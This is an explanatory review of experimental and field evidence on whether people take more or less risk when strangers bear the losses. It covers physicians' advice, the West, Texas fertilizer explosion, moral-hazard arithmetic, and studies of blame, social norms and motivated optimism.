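# Evidence on How People Gamble with Risks Borne by Strangers

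## Choosing for strangers and shifting risk onto them

In many risky decisions, one person or organisation (the *decider*) chooses whether to run a risk, and other people (the *risk-bearers*) suffer the loss if it goes wrong, whether or not they had a say. For more than half a century, psychologists and economists have asked whether deciders take more or less risk than they would if the risk were their own, and they still disagree. Some think responsibility for others makes people careful, while others think people gamble when they keep the gain and someone else takes the loss. Many researchers now doubt that people have any general attitude to such risks and think the answer depends on the circumstances of the decision.

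Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, asked 242 American primary care physicians to choose between two treatments for colon cancer. One gave a better chance of survival but could cause unpleasant lasting effects, while the other avoided those effects but had a higher death rate. The patient bears the consequences of either treatment, and the doctor's pay is the same. Of the physicians who imagined being the patient, 37.8% chose the deadlier treatment, but only 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. In a bird flu scenario given to another 698 physicians, 62.9% chose the deadlier option for themselves and 48.5% recommended it to a patient.

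In April 2013, about thirty tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded at a company's storage site in West, Texas, about 550 feet from the nearest school. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). The board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) put the losses at nearly $250 million. The company's liability insurance stopped at $1 million, about 0.4% of that. Texas required amusement ride operators to carry $1.5 million of insurance but required none from fertilizer storage sites. The company filed for bankruptcy, according to *Final report on West Fertilizer Explosion released*, by the local television station KXXV. The board listed poor awareness of the hazard among the reasons the accident was so severe, so the owners may never have weighed the gamble,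 even though the company stood to profit while others bore most of the possible losses.

The doctor is *choosing for another*, because the patient receives both the gain and the loss and the doctor's own payoff does not change. The fertilizer company was *shifting risk*, because it received at least part of the gain while much of the loss fell on others. A *self-other difference* is the gap between the risk people take for themselves and the risk they take for someone else in the same task. The doctor has no selfish reason to take more or less risk, so any such difference must come from something else, such as sympathy, detachment, fear of blame or a wrong guess about what the patient wants. The company had a financial reason to run the risk, which is enough to predict that it might do so without a theory of how people feel about strangers.

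Researchers often use "risk-taking for others" to mean both choosing for strangers and shifting risk onto them, which causes much of the apparent conflict in their findings. *Risk-taking on Behalf of Others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2017) lists twenty experiments whose results seem to conflict. Sorting them by what the decider stood to gain explains part of the disagreement. In three experiments the decider had a money incentive, and all three found more risk-taking with other people's money. In six the decider belonged to the group whose money was at stake; five of those found more caution and one found no difference. Results from the other eleven are still mixed.

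### The arithmetic

Suppose a project yields a gain G with probability 1−p and a loss L with probability p. The decider receives a share g of the gain and bears a share s of the loss, and everyone else gets the rest. A risk-neutral decider, meaning one who cares only about the average result, goes ahead when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

(1−p) × gG > p × sL, or equivalently p/(1−p) < gG/(sL)

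The left side of the second version is the odds of disaster. For everyone taken together, g and s both equal 1, so the limit is G/L.

With G = 100 and L = 900, the joint limit is odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of disaster. If the decider gets half of the gain and bears 1% of the loss, the decider's limit rises to 50/9, or about 5.6 to 1, which is about an 85% chance of disaster. The table gives the average result for each side at four levels of risk.

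| Chance of disaster | Decider | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +48 | +22 | +70 |
| 8% | +45 | −25 | +20 |
| 50% | +21 | −421 | −400 |
| 90% | −3 | −797 | −800 |

At even odds the project destroys 400 on average and still pays the decider about 21.

Expressed as odds, the highest risk the decider will accept is always g/s times the highest the group would accept, here fifty times. The two limits differ because the decider's shares of the gain and the loss are unequal, not because the decider's stake is small. A manager with 1% of the gain and 1% of the loss would stop at a 10% risk, as the group would. A decider whose share of the loss is larger than their share of the gain is too cautious. An official who gets a tenth of the credit and half of the blame would refuse any risk above about 2%, and so would turn down projects that leave the group as a whole better off.

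*Moral hazard* is the incentive to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A common source is *limited liability*, a legal or contractual cap on how much of a loss the decider must pay. Such a cap distorts the incentive more as the possible harm grows. With a cap of 9 and L = 900, the decider bears the 1% share used above. If the worst accident becomes ten times worse, the decider still pays 9 and still accepts risks up to 85%, but the joint limit drops to about 1.1%.

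The formula assumes that the decider is risk-neutral and knows p. Most people are not risk-neutral, and a decider who dislikes risk will stop sooner, although a capped loss weakens this effect. In practice, the decider also often has to estimate p. In the experiment in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, people were more optimistic about an investment when its failure could harm others. This is an example of *motivated belief*, in which people's estimates shift toward what they would like to be true. Such a decider has too high a limit for p and also underestimates p.

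For the doctor, g and s are both zero, so the formula gives no answer, and we need experiments to learn how people choose for others.

### Three yardsticks

Whether a choice is reckless or timid depends on what it is compared with. Most laboratory studies compare it with what the decider would choose for themselves, because the experimenter can observe both choices. But the decider's own taste for risk isn't necessarily right for anyone else. A bold investor who puts a cautious client's savings into safe bonds shows a large self-other difference but has arguably done the job well.

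Another standard is what the risk-bearers would accept. Using it means taking their wishes seriously, which is its main attraction, but it is much harder to apply. The decider may be unable to ask them, they may disagree with one another, and their stated values may not match their choices.

The remaining yardstick is the best total result, counting everyone's gains and losses. This is the joint limit in the arithmetic above. By this yardstick, a project can be acceptable even if it makes some people worse off, as long as others gain more. In the 8% row of the table, the total is positive, but everyone except the decider loses 25 on average and would have good reason to object. If the decider paid them 30 in advance, both sides would gain on average. Without the payment, the project is acceptable by this yardstick but not by the other.

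In the medical studies, the verdict on the physicians' advice depends on the standard used to judge it. Judged by their own choices, the physicians were too cautious with patients, since they steered patients away from a treatment that more of the physicians would have taken themselves. Ubel drew the opposite conclusion in Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011). People in the team's research had rated life with a colostomy or paralysis as better than death, so by their own values the treatment with more survivors was the right one. Ubel therefore considered the physicians' advice sound and thought emotion had distorted the choices they made for themselves.

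What patients would accept is less clear. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) had 2,399 members of the public imagine a deadly flu and a vaccination that lowered the overall risk. Of those who imagined being a physician with a single patient, 73% chose vaccination, compared with 48% of those who imagined being the patient. A physician who follows the first group saves more lives but overrides what about half of the second group would have chosen. Whether that is a distortion depends on whether the physician's choice is judged by lives saved or by what patients would choose for themselves.

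### How the laboratory tasks work

In a *lottery choice*, people pick one gamble from a list. Eriksen and colleagues offered 190 Norwegian students six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest paid 100 kroner either way. The fifth paid 43 or 214, and the sixth paid 7 or 250, which is riskier but has the same average. Each student chose once for themselves and once for another participant, and the study used the number of the chosen gamble to measure risk-taking.

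In an *investment task*, people decide how much of a sum to put at risk. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019), in *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, gave each student nine euros. The investment had a one-in-three chance of earning a profit of two and a half times the amount invested; otherwise, it was lost. Each euro invested gained about 17 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor would have invested all nine. When investing for themselves, the students invested about half.

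The task is useful because the experimenter can change the payoffs and keep everything else the same. Füllbrunn and Luhan had "money managers" invest for six clients. Some managers had no stake in the result, which is choosing for another. Some had the same stake as each client, which makes g and s equal. Others received 5% of the clients' gains and bore none of their losses, which makes s zero, so the formula sets no upper limit on p. Managers invested less for clients than for themselves under the first two arrangements and more under the third. Füllbrunn and Luhan treat low investment as the responsible choice, though they report a reviewer's objection that responsibility could equally mean earning the clients as much as possible on average.

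A *hypothetical scenario* describes a decision that nobody will carry out, which lets researchers ask about cancer or mass layoffs. In one that Eriksen and colleagues used, a person must change jobs. One job keeps their income the same, and the other offers an even chance of doubling it or losing a third. Of the three tasks in the study, only this one produced a clear average difference, with students choosing less risk for the other person. It was also the only task whose wording changed from choosing to advising, which may explain some of the result. Only 3% of the students were consistently bolder, or consistently more careful, with other people's money across all three tasks.

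Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, found no detectable difference between real and hypothetical decisions in the studies they pooled. This only partly justifies trusting hypothetical answers, because the real decisions mostly involved small sums of money and the medical ones were all hypothetical. No experiment of this kind has a payoff like the one in West.

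People's willingness to gamble also depends on how a choice is described. Suppose 300 jobs are at risk. In a *gain frame*, a manager can save 100 for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 300 and otherwise save none. In a *loss frame*, the manager can lose 200 for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of losing none and otherwise lose all 300. The options are identical, yet people tend to prefer the certain option in the gain frame and gamble more in the loss frame. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, found this shift in all four of his experiments, most of them with working professionals, but no consistent difference between choices people made for themselves and for others.

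Some tasks are hard to classify as either a gain frame or a loss frame. Batteux and colleagues class an investment task as a gain frame with a possible loss, since the investor can end up with less than the starting sum. But Füllbrunn and Luhan showed their students only final totals on screen, all zero or above, and suspect that the students perceived only gains.

To compare tasks measured in kroner, euros and points on a scale, researchers convert each result to an *effect size*, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. In the job question, the average answer on a four-point scale was 2.37 for oneself and 2.16 for another person, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. The difference of 0.21 is therefore about 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers write this as *d*, or as *g* after a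 correction for small samples (not the share g in the arithmetic). Batteux and colleagues follow the convention that a positive number means more risk for others, so this result is −0.23.

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average person in one condition above about 58% of people in the other, and an effect of 0.5 puts them above about 69%. Even with a medium effect, the two groups overlap a great deal, so knowing which condition someone was in does little to predict what they will do.

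A finding of "no difference" also doesn't rule out a small effect. Mayiwar's experiment with 271 financial advisers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36, so it could easily have missed one of 0.2. Across a whole profession, a difference of that size could still affect many clients.

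## The case that people are careful with other people's risks

Pooling many small experiments can reveal an effect that each one alone would miss. The researcher Pavel Atanasov pooled 28 comparisons from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants in all, and found that people chose less risk for others than for themselves. His abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, gives an average effect of 0.15. (Atanasov counts extra caution as positive, the reverse of the convention that Batteux and colleagues use.)

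That average combines two different results. In the 14 comparisons where a loss was possible, the effect was 0.33, meaning the average person choosing for someone else was more careful than about 63% of people choosing for themselves. In the other 14, where the outcomes differed only in the size of the gain, the effect was −0.06, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The strongest form of the view is therefore that people responsible for someone else become more careful when that person could be injured or left worse off, but not necessarily when only the size of a gain is at stake. The overall average remains in dispute, since Batteux and colleagues found no general difference and *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) describes studies with results in both directions.

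Atanasov's evidence is weaker for decisions about strangers. The effect was 0.33 in the six comparisons where the decider and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship (roughly, one in which each could repay the other). Without such a relationship it was 0.11, which could be chance, so it's unclear whether people are careful with strangers' risks. It's also unclear whether the relationship matters, because chance would produce a gap that large between the two effects about 15% of the time.

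### Why responsibility might make people careful

Atanasov's explanation is that people choosing for others care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about earning credit for a gain.

This fills a gap in the earlier arithmetic, which gave no answer for a decider with no share in the gain or the loss. Suppose the decider receives credit worth C if the gamble succeeds and blame that costs B if it fails. The decider then accepts the risk when

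p/(1−p) < C/B

For everyone taken together, the project with a gain of 100 and a loss of 900 is worth doing if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the decider values credit at 10 and avoiding blame at 200, the decider's limit is odds of 1 to 20, or just under 5%. Fear of blame makes this decider too cautious by the standard of the total result, because blame outweighs credit by twenty to one while the loss outweighs the gain by only nine to one.

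Guilt would enter the formula in the same way, but people can feel guilty even if nobody knows what they did. People who expect to feel guilty should therefore stay careful even when nobody can trace a loss back to them, while people who fear only blame should become less careful.

Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, favor a different explanation, which they call *social values theory*. On this theory, people choosing for themselves weigh many things, including what others would think, but when they choose for someone else they mostly just pick whatever the people around them approve of. Responsibility for someone else can therefore make people more cautious or bolder, depending on which society approves of in that situation.

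### Safe friends and bold friends

To test the theory, Stone and colleagues first had to find out what students approve of. They gave 309 students 31 everyday dilemmas, each with a risky and a safe option, and asked what they would do, what their ideal self would do, and how far their social group would approve of each option. In dilemmas about physical safety, students said their ideal selves would take fewer risks than they would. In dilemmas about romance, they said their ideal selves would take the risk 63% of the time, while they themselves would take it only 34% of the time.

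The researchers then gave eight safety dilemmas and four romantic ones to 270 other students. Some decided for themselves, some decided for a friend they named, and some predicted what that friend would do. The table shows how often each group picked the risky option.

| | Own choice | Prediction of friend's choice | Choice made for friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 30.5% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
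| Romance | 54.9% | 53.1% | 77.2% |

About half of the students would have stayed in a plane seat next to someone with the flu, but only 16% would have let a friend stay there. In the romantic dilemmas, 58% would have asked an attractive person to dance, and 91% would have had their friend do it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generally more cautious on behalf of others. They are also evidence against the idea that people feel their own fears more strongly than a friend's, because that should make them more careful for themselves in both kinds of dilemma. The students didn't misjudge their friends, either. They expected a friend to take about as many risks as they would, but chose differently for the friend. They overrode the friend's wishes if the standard is what the risk-bearer would accept, even if their choice kept the friend safer.

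A second experiment, with 312 students, used more serious dangers, such as a bird flu outbreak and a radioactive bomb. Students again chose more safety for a friend than for themselves, choosing that the friend wear a mask more often or stay away from the contaminated area longer. This time, students who made predictions expected the friend to be less careful than themselves.

Stone and colleagues picked dilemmas in which students clearly approved of one answer, so the experiments don't show how often real decisions have a clearly approved answer. In the first experiment, only four of the eight safety dilemmas showed a statistically significant difference when analyzed individually. All the choices were hypothetical and concerned friends. Some evidence suggests that the theory applies more widely. Stone and colleagues report that in an earlier study of romantic dilemmas, students pushed a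 "typical student" toward risk just as they pushed a friend. In *What Factors Moderate Self-Other Discrepancies in Decision Making?* (2016), young adults decided whether to buy a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus for themselves or for another person. Their choices for the other person were closer to the social norm than their choices for themselves when that person's preferences agreed with the norm.

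### Real money and a shared result

Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf (2015), in *Social responsibility promotes conservative risk behavior*, paid people according to their choices, so the stakes were real, unlike in choices made for hypothetical friends. A university press release about the research, with the same title (Magelssen, 2015), describes 64 students in Cologne choosing between pairs of options with different payoffs. Some choices affected only the student who made them, and others also affected a second student who had no say. The students chose more safely when someone else's money was involved.

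The decider had money at stake in both cases, so the extra caution was in addition to any caution people already had about their own earnings. Bolton and colleagues tested whether a wish for equal outcomes might explain it, and found no link between the extra caution and the taste for fairness that people show when outcomes are certain. In the press release, Bolton suggests instead that people may want others to see them as cautious "because that's good for their reputation."

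*Essays on Behavior under Risk and Uncertainty* (Stauf, 2012), a doctoral thesis by one of the three researchers, describes the change more modestly: "a number of individuals" took a different amount of risk when a passive second person was affected. An average shift toward caution may therefore come from a minority who change a lot while most people do not change.

After seeing someone else's choice, the students also moved toward it, whether it was bold or timid, both when choosing for themselves and when another person's money was involved. Responsibility made them more cautious, but seeing someone choose boldly could make them less so.

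### What the physicians were choosing between

The physicians in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* are the best-known case of professional caution, but it takes some care to say what they were cautious about. McCredie (2011), in *Answering the tricky question*, sets out the two colon cancer treatments:

| | Cured, no complications | Cured, with complications | Dead within two years |
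|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment with complications | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Treatment without complications | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The 4% consisted of a 1% chance each of a colostomy, chronic diarrhea, an intermittently blocked bowel and a wound infection. The treatment without complications swapped this 4% chance of living with a complication for an additional 4% chance of dying. Physicians chose it more often for themselves than they recommended it to patients. More than 90% of the people the researchers asked preferred any of these complications to death.

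In the bird flu scenario that Moyer (2011) describes in *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients*, one in ten infected people would die without treatment. Treatment lowered the overall death rate, but the drug itself killed 1% of patients and left 4% permanently paralyzed.

Because the researchers assigned physicians to the two roles at random, the role probably caused the difference. In both scenarios the difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation, about the size of Atanasov's effect for choices with possible losses. Physicians advising a patient were more careful about death but less careful about complications, so "caution" describes only part of the difference. In the flu case they were also more willing to cause harm with a drug, so fear of doing damage alone doesn't explain their choices.

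McCredie reports that the researchers suspected two biases are weaker when people decide for others, an explanation that has little to do with responsibility. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from failing to act. *Betrayal aversion* is the feeling that harm is worse when it comes from something meant to protect you.

A survey of the public by Zikmund-Fisher, Ubel and colleagues fits the part about omission bias. In every role, participants chose the vaccine more often for others than for themselves. They also chose chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer more often for their child (72%) than for themselves (60%). (Accounts of the vaccine results differ on one point. Infection Control Today's *Vaccinate or Not?*, based on a university release, gives 63% for people acting as a patient's physician and 73% for those acting as a hospital's medical director.)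 The survey fits less well with Ubel's view that emotion distorts the choices people make for themselves, because people reported more emotion when deciding for a child or a patient than for themselves. Zikmund-Fisher guessed that an agonizing choice for someone else is easier to imagine than an illness one doesn't have.

According to the release, doctors and medical directors also need choices they can defend, and treating a patient is easier to justify than doing nothing and leaving the patient exposed to a greater risk. If so, fear of blame helped the patients here, because the choice that was easiest to defend also saved more lives.

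### Who the caution protects

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2012) concluded in *On defensive decision making* that worry about legal consequences strongly influences what doctors choose for their patients, and that patients therefore "cannot blindly follow their doctor's advice." Stone and colleagues cite the same research as finding that doctors chose less risk for patients than for themselves, and suggest that a professional norm of caution could explain the difference. Legal worry and the norm are hard to separate in practice, because a doctor who follows the norm is also harder to sue.

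Fear of blame doesn't always favor safety. A manager who accepts a certain loss is clearly responsible for it, whereas one who gambles might avoid the loss and can otherwise blame bad luck. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (2018) describes two studies based on this reasoning. The researchers expected people choosing for others to take sure gains more often, and sure losses less often, than people choosing for themselves. They found the expected difference for gains but no difference for losses.

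That is nearly the opposite of Atanasov's pattern. The tasks may explain part of the conflict, since a gamble that might leave someone worse off differs from a choice between a certain loss and a possible one. Still, if anticipated blame consistently made people cautious whenever losses were possible, some sign of it should have appeared.

Some apparent caution may be a way of giving other people less. Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, ran two preregistered experiments with 58 and 67 people. Participants learned what several decks of cards paid by drawing from them, then chose one deck for themselves and one for an anonymous person in the room. The choice for the other person did not affect the decider's own payment.

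When two decks had the same average payoff but one varied more, people chose almost identically for themselves and for the other person. Their choices differed only when the riskier deck also had a higher average payoff. In one such choice, the safe deck paid between £2 and £3 and the risky deck between £2.50 and £6.50. People took the risky deck for themselves 80% of the time but gave it to the other person only 49% of the time. It's hard to see how choosing the safe deck helped the other person, since the risky deck's worst payoff matched the safe deck's average.

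The researchers also offered choices in which one deck had a higher average and no extra risk. In the first experiment, 26 of the 58 participants gave the other person the worse deck nearly every time. The researchers call these people anti-social. When the riskier deck was the better bet, they chose it 61 percentage points more often for themselves than for the other person. Among the 25 who consistently gave the other person the better deck, the gap was about 7 points, which could be due to chance. The second experiment had fewer anti-social participants, 13 of 67, but showed the same pattern.

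Some of this is close to true by definition, since anyone who always gives the other person the lower average will pick the safe deck whenever it has the lower average. No deck could lose money, so these experiments belong with the gains-only choices in which Atanasov also found no extra caution, and they don't explain why a doctor avoids a deadly treatment. They show that a safe choice made for a stranger doesn't prove concern for that stranger, and that comparing it with the decider's choice for themselves can't reveal the motive.

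### When the decider stands to gain

Except in Bolton and colleagues' experiments, the people in these studies gave up nothing by being cautious. A student who keeps a friend out of an airplane seat loses no money, and neither does a physician who imagines recommending the less deadly treatment. A company, by contrast, gives up money when it declines a profitable risk.

Credit and blame can be added to the shares of gain and loss from the earlier arithmetic. The decider now goes ahead when

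p/(1−p) < (gG + C)/(sL + B)

Suppose, as before, that the decider gets half of the gain of 100 and bears 1% of the loss of 900. Without credit or blame, this decider would accept up to an 85% chance of disaster. If credit is worth 10 and blame is as bad as losing 200, the limit drops to about 22%, which is still more than twice the 10% that would be best for everyone. The same credit and blame made a decider with nothing to gain too cautious. Blame would have to be as bad as losing 531 to bring this decider's limit down to 10%.

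The restraint also depends on whether people find out who was responsible. If they trace only half of all disasters to the decider, the expected penalty from blame falls to 100 and the limit rises to about 36%. Guilt wouldn't weaken in this way. Social values theory instead predicts that deciders will be careful or bold depending on which trait the people whose opinion they value admire.

Under all three explanations, a large enough profit can outweigh caution. But they predict that people who keep the gain will take less risk with a stranger's money or safety than their own payoff alone would justify, especially when the harm is visible and easy to trace. The stronger claim, that responsibility makes people careful even when they profit from the risk, holds only if they take less risk than they would if the whole gain and the whole loss were theirs.

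## The case that people gamble when they keep the gain and others bear the loss

Economists who study moral hazard expect people to take more risk when they keep the gain and someone else bears part of the loss. They don't need to assume that these people are callous, because most people are more willing to gamble when they stand to lose less.

*Risking Other People's Money* (DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, 2014) models a manager who invests on behalf of others. In slides about the model, DeMarzo and colleagues start with the 2008 financial crisis, when firms such as AIG and Lehman Brothers lost heavily on very risky securities and outside investors could neither monitor nor understand what the managers were doing. A manager could earn bonuses from short-term gains while exposing the firm to a rare disaster, and limited liability spared the manager most of the losses. In the model, a manager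 may take such risks even when the investors are fully rational and pay the manager in the best way available. A manager whose results are bad enough has no hope of a bonus, and so has little reason to avoid a disaster.

Firms in trouble face a similar temptation. According to the theory in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a firm with limited liability always takes more risk than it would under full liability, even if it dislikes risk. If its value falls low enough, it will "bet for resurrection" by investing as much as it can in the risky project. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning or losing 100. An owner with 100 to lose gains nothing on average, but an owner with only 10 left gains 45 on average, because other people bear 90 of the loss if the gamble fails.

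### A small share of the profits

In Füllbrunn and Luhan's experiment, a small reward led students to invest more of other people's money. Students acting as managers with no stake in the result invested an average of €3.87 of each client's €9. A separate group, who received 5% of the profits and bore none of the losses, invested an average of €6.85. A manager in that group who risked all €54 belonging to the six clients could expect to earn about €2.25. The share of managers who invested everything was 6% in the first group and 37% in the second.

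Managers who shared in the profits apparently invested more than they thought their clients wanted. Füllbrunn and Luhan asked some managers to guess how much the others in their group would invest for themselves. Those with a share of the profits invested €1.57 more than their guess, while those with no stake invested €0.58 less.

It's less clear that the extra risk hurt the clients. The investment was profitable on average, and a 5% fee took little of the profit, so these clients could expect to end up with €9.86, compared with €9.65 for clients whose managers had no stake.

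Füllbrunn and Luhan therefore ran a version in which managers took half of the profits. Each euro invested now cost the client 25 cents on average. Managers still invested €6.03 per client, which reduced each client's expected earnings to €7.49. At that level, a manager could expect to gain about €15, while the six clients together could expect to lose about €9. The investment still raised the expected total for the manager and clients combined, but the clients, who bore the risk, would not have accepted it.

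Raising the fee tenfold did not make managers invest more. Perhaps 5% was already enough to influence any manager who would respond to a fee, or perhaps the larger reward encouraged investment while the greater harm to clients discouraged it. Managers showed some restraint under both fees. Most invested less than the full €9, although a purely selfish manager would have invested it all because the manager could lose nothing.

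In *Risking Other People's Money*, which shares its main title with the model above, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) report an experiment with a large and varied sample. They found that people respond to bonuses and rivalry "without much apparent concern for stakeholders," although personality made a difference. They conclude that indifference to other people's risks can be widespread even without "financial psychopaths."

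### Betting on red and blue dots

These experiments show that people respond to incentives, but not what they tell themselves when they do. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, take up a suggestion by the economist Nicholas Barberis. People want to make money, but they also want to feel good about themselves, which is hard if they know their actions could ruin others. They could take a smaller gamble, or they could persuade themselves that the gamble is safer than it is, which is an example of motivated belief.

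Barberis suggests that before the 2008 crisis, traders on banks' mortgage desks may have underestimated the risk of their investments, and rating agencies may have convinced themselves that products built on risky mortgages deserved the top rating. The products were so complicated that it was hard to prove anyone wrong.

To test the idea, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues recruited 286 people for sessions at a Berlin university in 2019 and 2021. In each round, an investor received €8 and chose what percentage to put into a risky investment. If it succeeded, the investor gained 75% of the amount invested. If it failed, the whole amount was normally lost.

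Before deciding, the investor saw a square of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. The investment would succeed if there were more red dots than blue, and fail if there were more blue. Each outcome had a 50% chance before the dots appeared. The investor didn't have time to count the dots and had to judge by eye. The investor then entered the estimated chance of success and the amount to invest on the same screen.

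The researchers repeated this under different rules about who would pay for a failure:

| Rule | Investor's share of the loss | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | Nobody |
| Matched | 25% | One stranger |
| Diffusion | 25% | All the loss-takers in the session, equally |
| No Matches | 25% | Nobody; the rest of the loss disappears |

Under the Matched rule, the stranger had no say and gained nothing if the investment succeeded. In the earlier arithmetic, the investor's share of the gain (g) is 1 and their share of the loss (s) is 0.25. The investment is worth making for the investor and the stranger together if the chance of failure is below about 43%, but it is worth making for the investor alone at any chance below 75%.

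Everyone played ten rounds under each of three rules. Two were Baseline and Matched, and the third was Diffusion in the 2019 sessions and No Matches in the 2021 sessions. Half of the participants bore losses under the Matched and Diffusion rules, which left 143 investors whose choices the researchers analyzed. Each investor saw the same numbers of red dots under every rule, but in new patterns that hid the repetition. This let the researchers check whether the same person read equivalent evidence differently when a stranger would bear the loss from a mistake.

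For the same number of red dots, investors put the chance of success about 4 percentage points higher under the Matched rule than under Baseline. They also invested about 13 percentage points more of their €8, or roughly one euro. For example, with 215 red dots, the average estimate rose from 59% to 68%, and the average investment rose from 41% to 65% of the €8.

The estimates barely changed when the evidence was clear, with either 120 or 280 red dots. This fits the idea that people can fool themselves only when the evidence is ambiguous. But the pattern wasn't perfect, since with 190 red dots, investors were slightly less optimistic when a stranger could lose money.

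### How much of the extra risk came from optimism

Investors under the Matched rule had two reasons to invest more. They lost less if the gamble failed, and they thought it was more likely to succeed. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues used the dots to separate these reasons. Adding red dots doesn't change who pays for a failure, so the researchers assumed it affects investment only by changing what people believe.

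They compared grids with different numbers of red dots and found that each extra point in the estimated chance of success raised investment by about 1.1 points. Exposing strangers to the loss, under either Matched or Diffusion, raised the estimate by about 3.7 points. Optimism therefore accounted for about 4 points of extra investment (3.7 × 1.1). Another 8 points came from the cheaper gamble and any other effects that didn't depend on the estimate.

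Optimism therefore explains about a third of the increase. The abstract of the journal version (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2025, *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*) gives the share as "more than one third," while the 2023 manuscript's estimates range from 31% to 34%, depending on which personal characteristics the analysis controls for.

One weakness is that investors entered both numbers on the same screen. Someone could have decided to invest a lot and then typed in an estimate to match, so that the investment caused the optimism rather than the reverse. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues accept that the relationship is uncertain and suggest varying the order of the two questions. In the 2021 sessions they paid up to €2 under each rule for accurate estimates, and detected no difference from the unpaid estimates. That counts against the idea that investors typed in any convenient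 number, but €2 may be too little to keep people from deceiving themselves.

### More risk when someone could be hurt

Investors might also have become optimistic simply because they hoped to win. The No Matches rule tests this: the investor's own payoffs were the same as under Matched, but nobody else could lose money. If hope were the cause, investors should have been equally optimistic under both rules. But the same people's estimates were about 4.5 points above Baseline under Matched and within a point of Baseline under No Matches.

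This result also helps with the shared-screen problem. People became optimistic only when a stranger could be hurt. Under No Matches, they invested about 11 points more than under Baseline but did not raise their estimates, so investing more was not enough to make them optimistic.

The researchers had not expected the effect on the investments themselves. Before each set of rounds with dots, investors also made 11 investments under the same rule, with stated chances of success from 0% to 100%. The table shows how much more of the €8 they invested than under Baseline, in percentage points.

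| | Chance of success stated | Chance of success judged from dots |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could lose (No Matches) | +13.6 | +10.8 |
| A stranger could lose (Matched) | +11.4 | +15.3 |

When investors knew the odds, they took slightly less risk, by about 2 points, if a stranger could lose money. But when they had to judge the odds themselves, they took more risk if a stranger could lose, by about 4.6 points in a direct comparison.

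Bosch-Rosa and colleagues attribute this to concern for others. Investors feel uncomfortable about exposing a stranger to a loss, so they come to see the investment as safer and therefore invest more. The researchers conclude that investors don't notice this happening. People who knowingly exaggerated the odds of success to look better would have no reason to risk more of their own money as well.

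Guilt makes deciders accept a smaller chance of disaster, but it may also make them estimate that chance as lower. When the odds were stated, only the first effect was possible, and investors became a little more careful. When they had to estimate the odds from the dots, the second effect seems to have been stronger. Investors and strangers never learned each other's identities, so fear of blame can't easily explain either result.

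The finding needs replication, as the researchers say. It comes from only 54 investors, and the No Matches rounds always came straight after the Matched rounds, so tiredness or practice might have lowered investment. But if people had become less willing to invest as the session went on, investment should also have fallen when the odds were stated, and it rose instead.

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite a related 2016 finding by the economist Christine Exley that people use risk as a reason to give less to charity. In both cases uncertainty makes a selfish choice easier to justify, whether that choice is a smaller gift or a bigger gamble.

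### One stranger or many

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues expected investors to gamble more when the loss was spread thinly over a crowd, because earlier experiments had found that people behave more selfishly toward large groups than toward individuals. They also expected less optimism under Diffusion, because investors who felt less responsible would have less to justify.

They found no detectable difference in either investments or estimates. If anything, investors put in about 1.8 points less when the loss was spread, and the margin of error allows for an increase of only about one point. This is fairly good evidence that spreading a loss over about ten people in the same session doesn't make investors much bolder. It doesn't show what happens when a loss falls on thousands of people who will never be in the same room as the investor.

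### How much conscience holds people back

The Matched rule directly tests the claim that responsibility makes people careful even when they profit from the risk. Investors took more risk under this rule than under Baseline, where they kept the whole gain and bore the whole loss. This was true both with the dots and with stated odds, so the claim fails here. The weaker claim, that people take less risk than their own payoff alone would justify, holds only when they know the odds.

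The best evidence of a stronger conscience comes from *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2013). The researchers gave €1.50 a round to each of 112 students in Magdeburg, who each faced a possible loss of €1. A student could spend up to 50 cents to prevent the loss. Each cent cut its probability by two percentage points, so spending all 50 removed the risk.

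Half of the students played a version in which they bore their own losses. Each cent they spent on prevention saved them two cents on average, so they should have spent the full 50 cents unless they enjoyed risk. All 112 played a version in which groups of four split every loss equally. Each cent a student spent in that version saved the student only half a cent, so a selfish student would have spent nothing, but it saved the other three members a cent and a half in total.

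Students spent 88% of the maximum on precautions when they bore their own losses and 57% when the group shared them. Sharing losses made them less careful, but the drop of 31 percentage points was less than a third of the 100-point drop that theory predicts.

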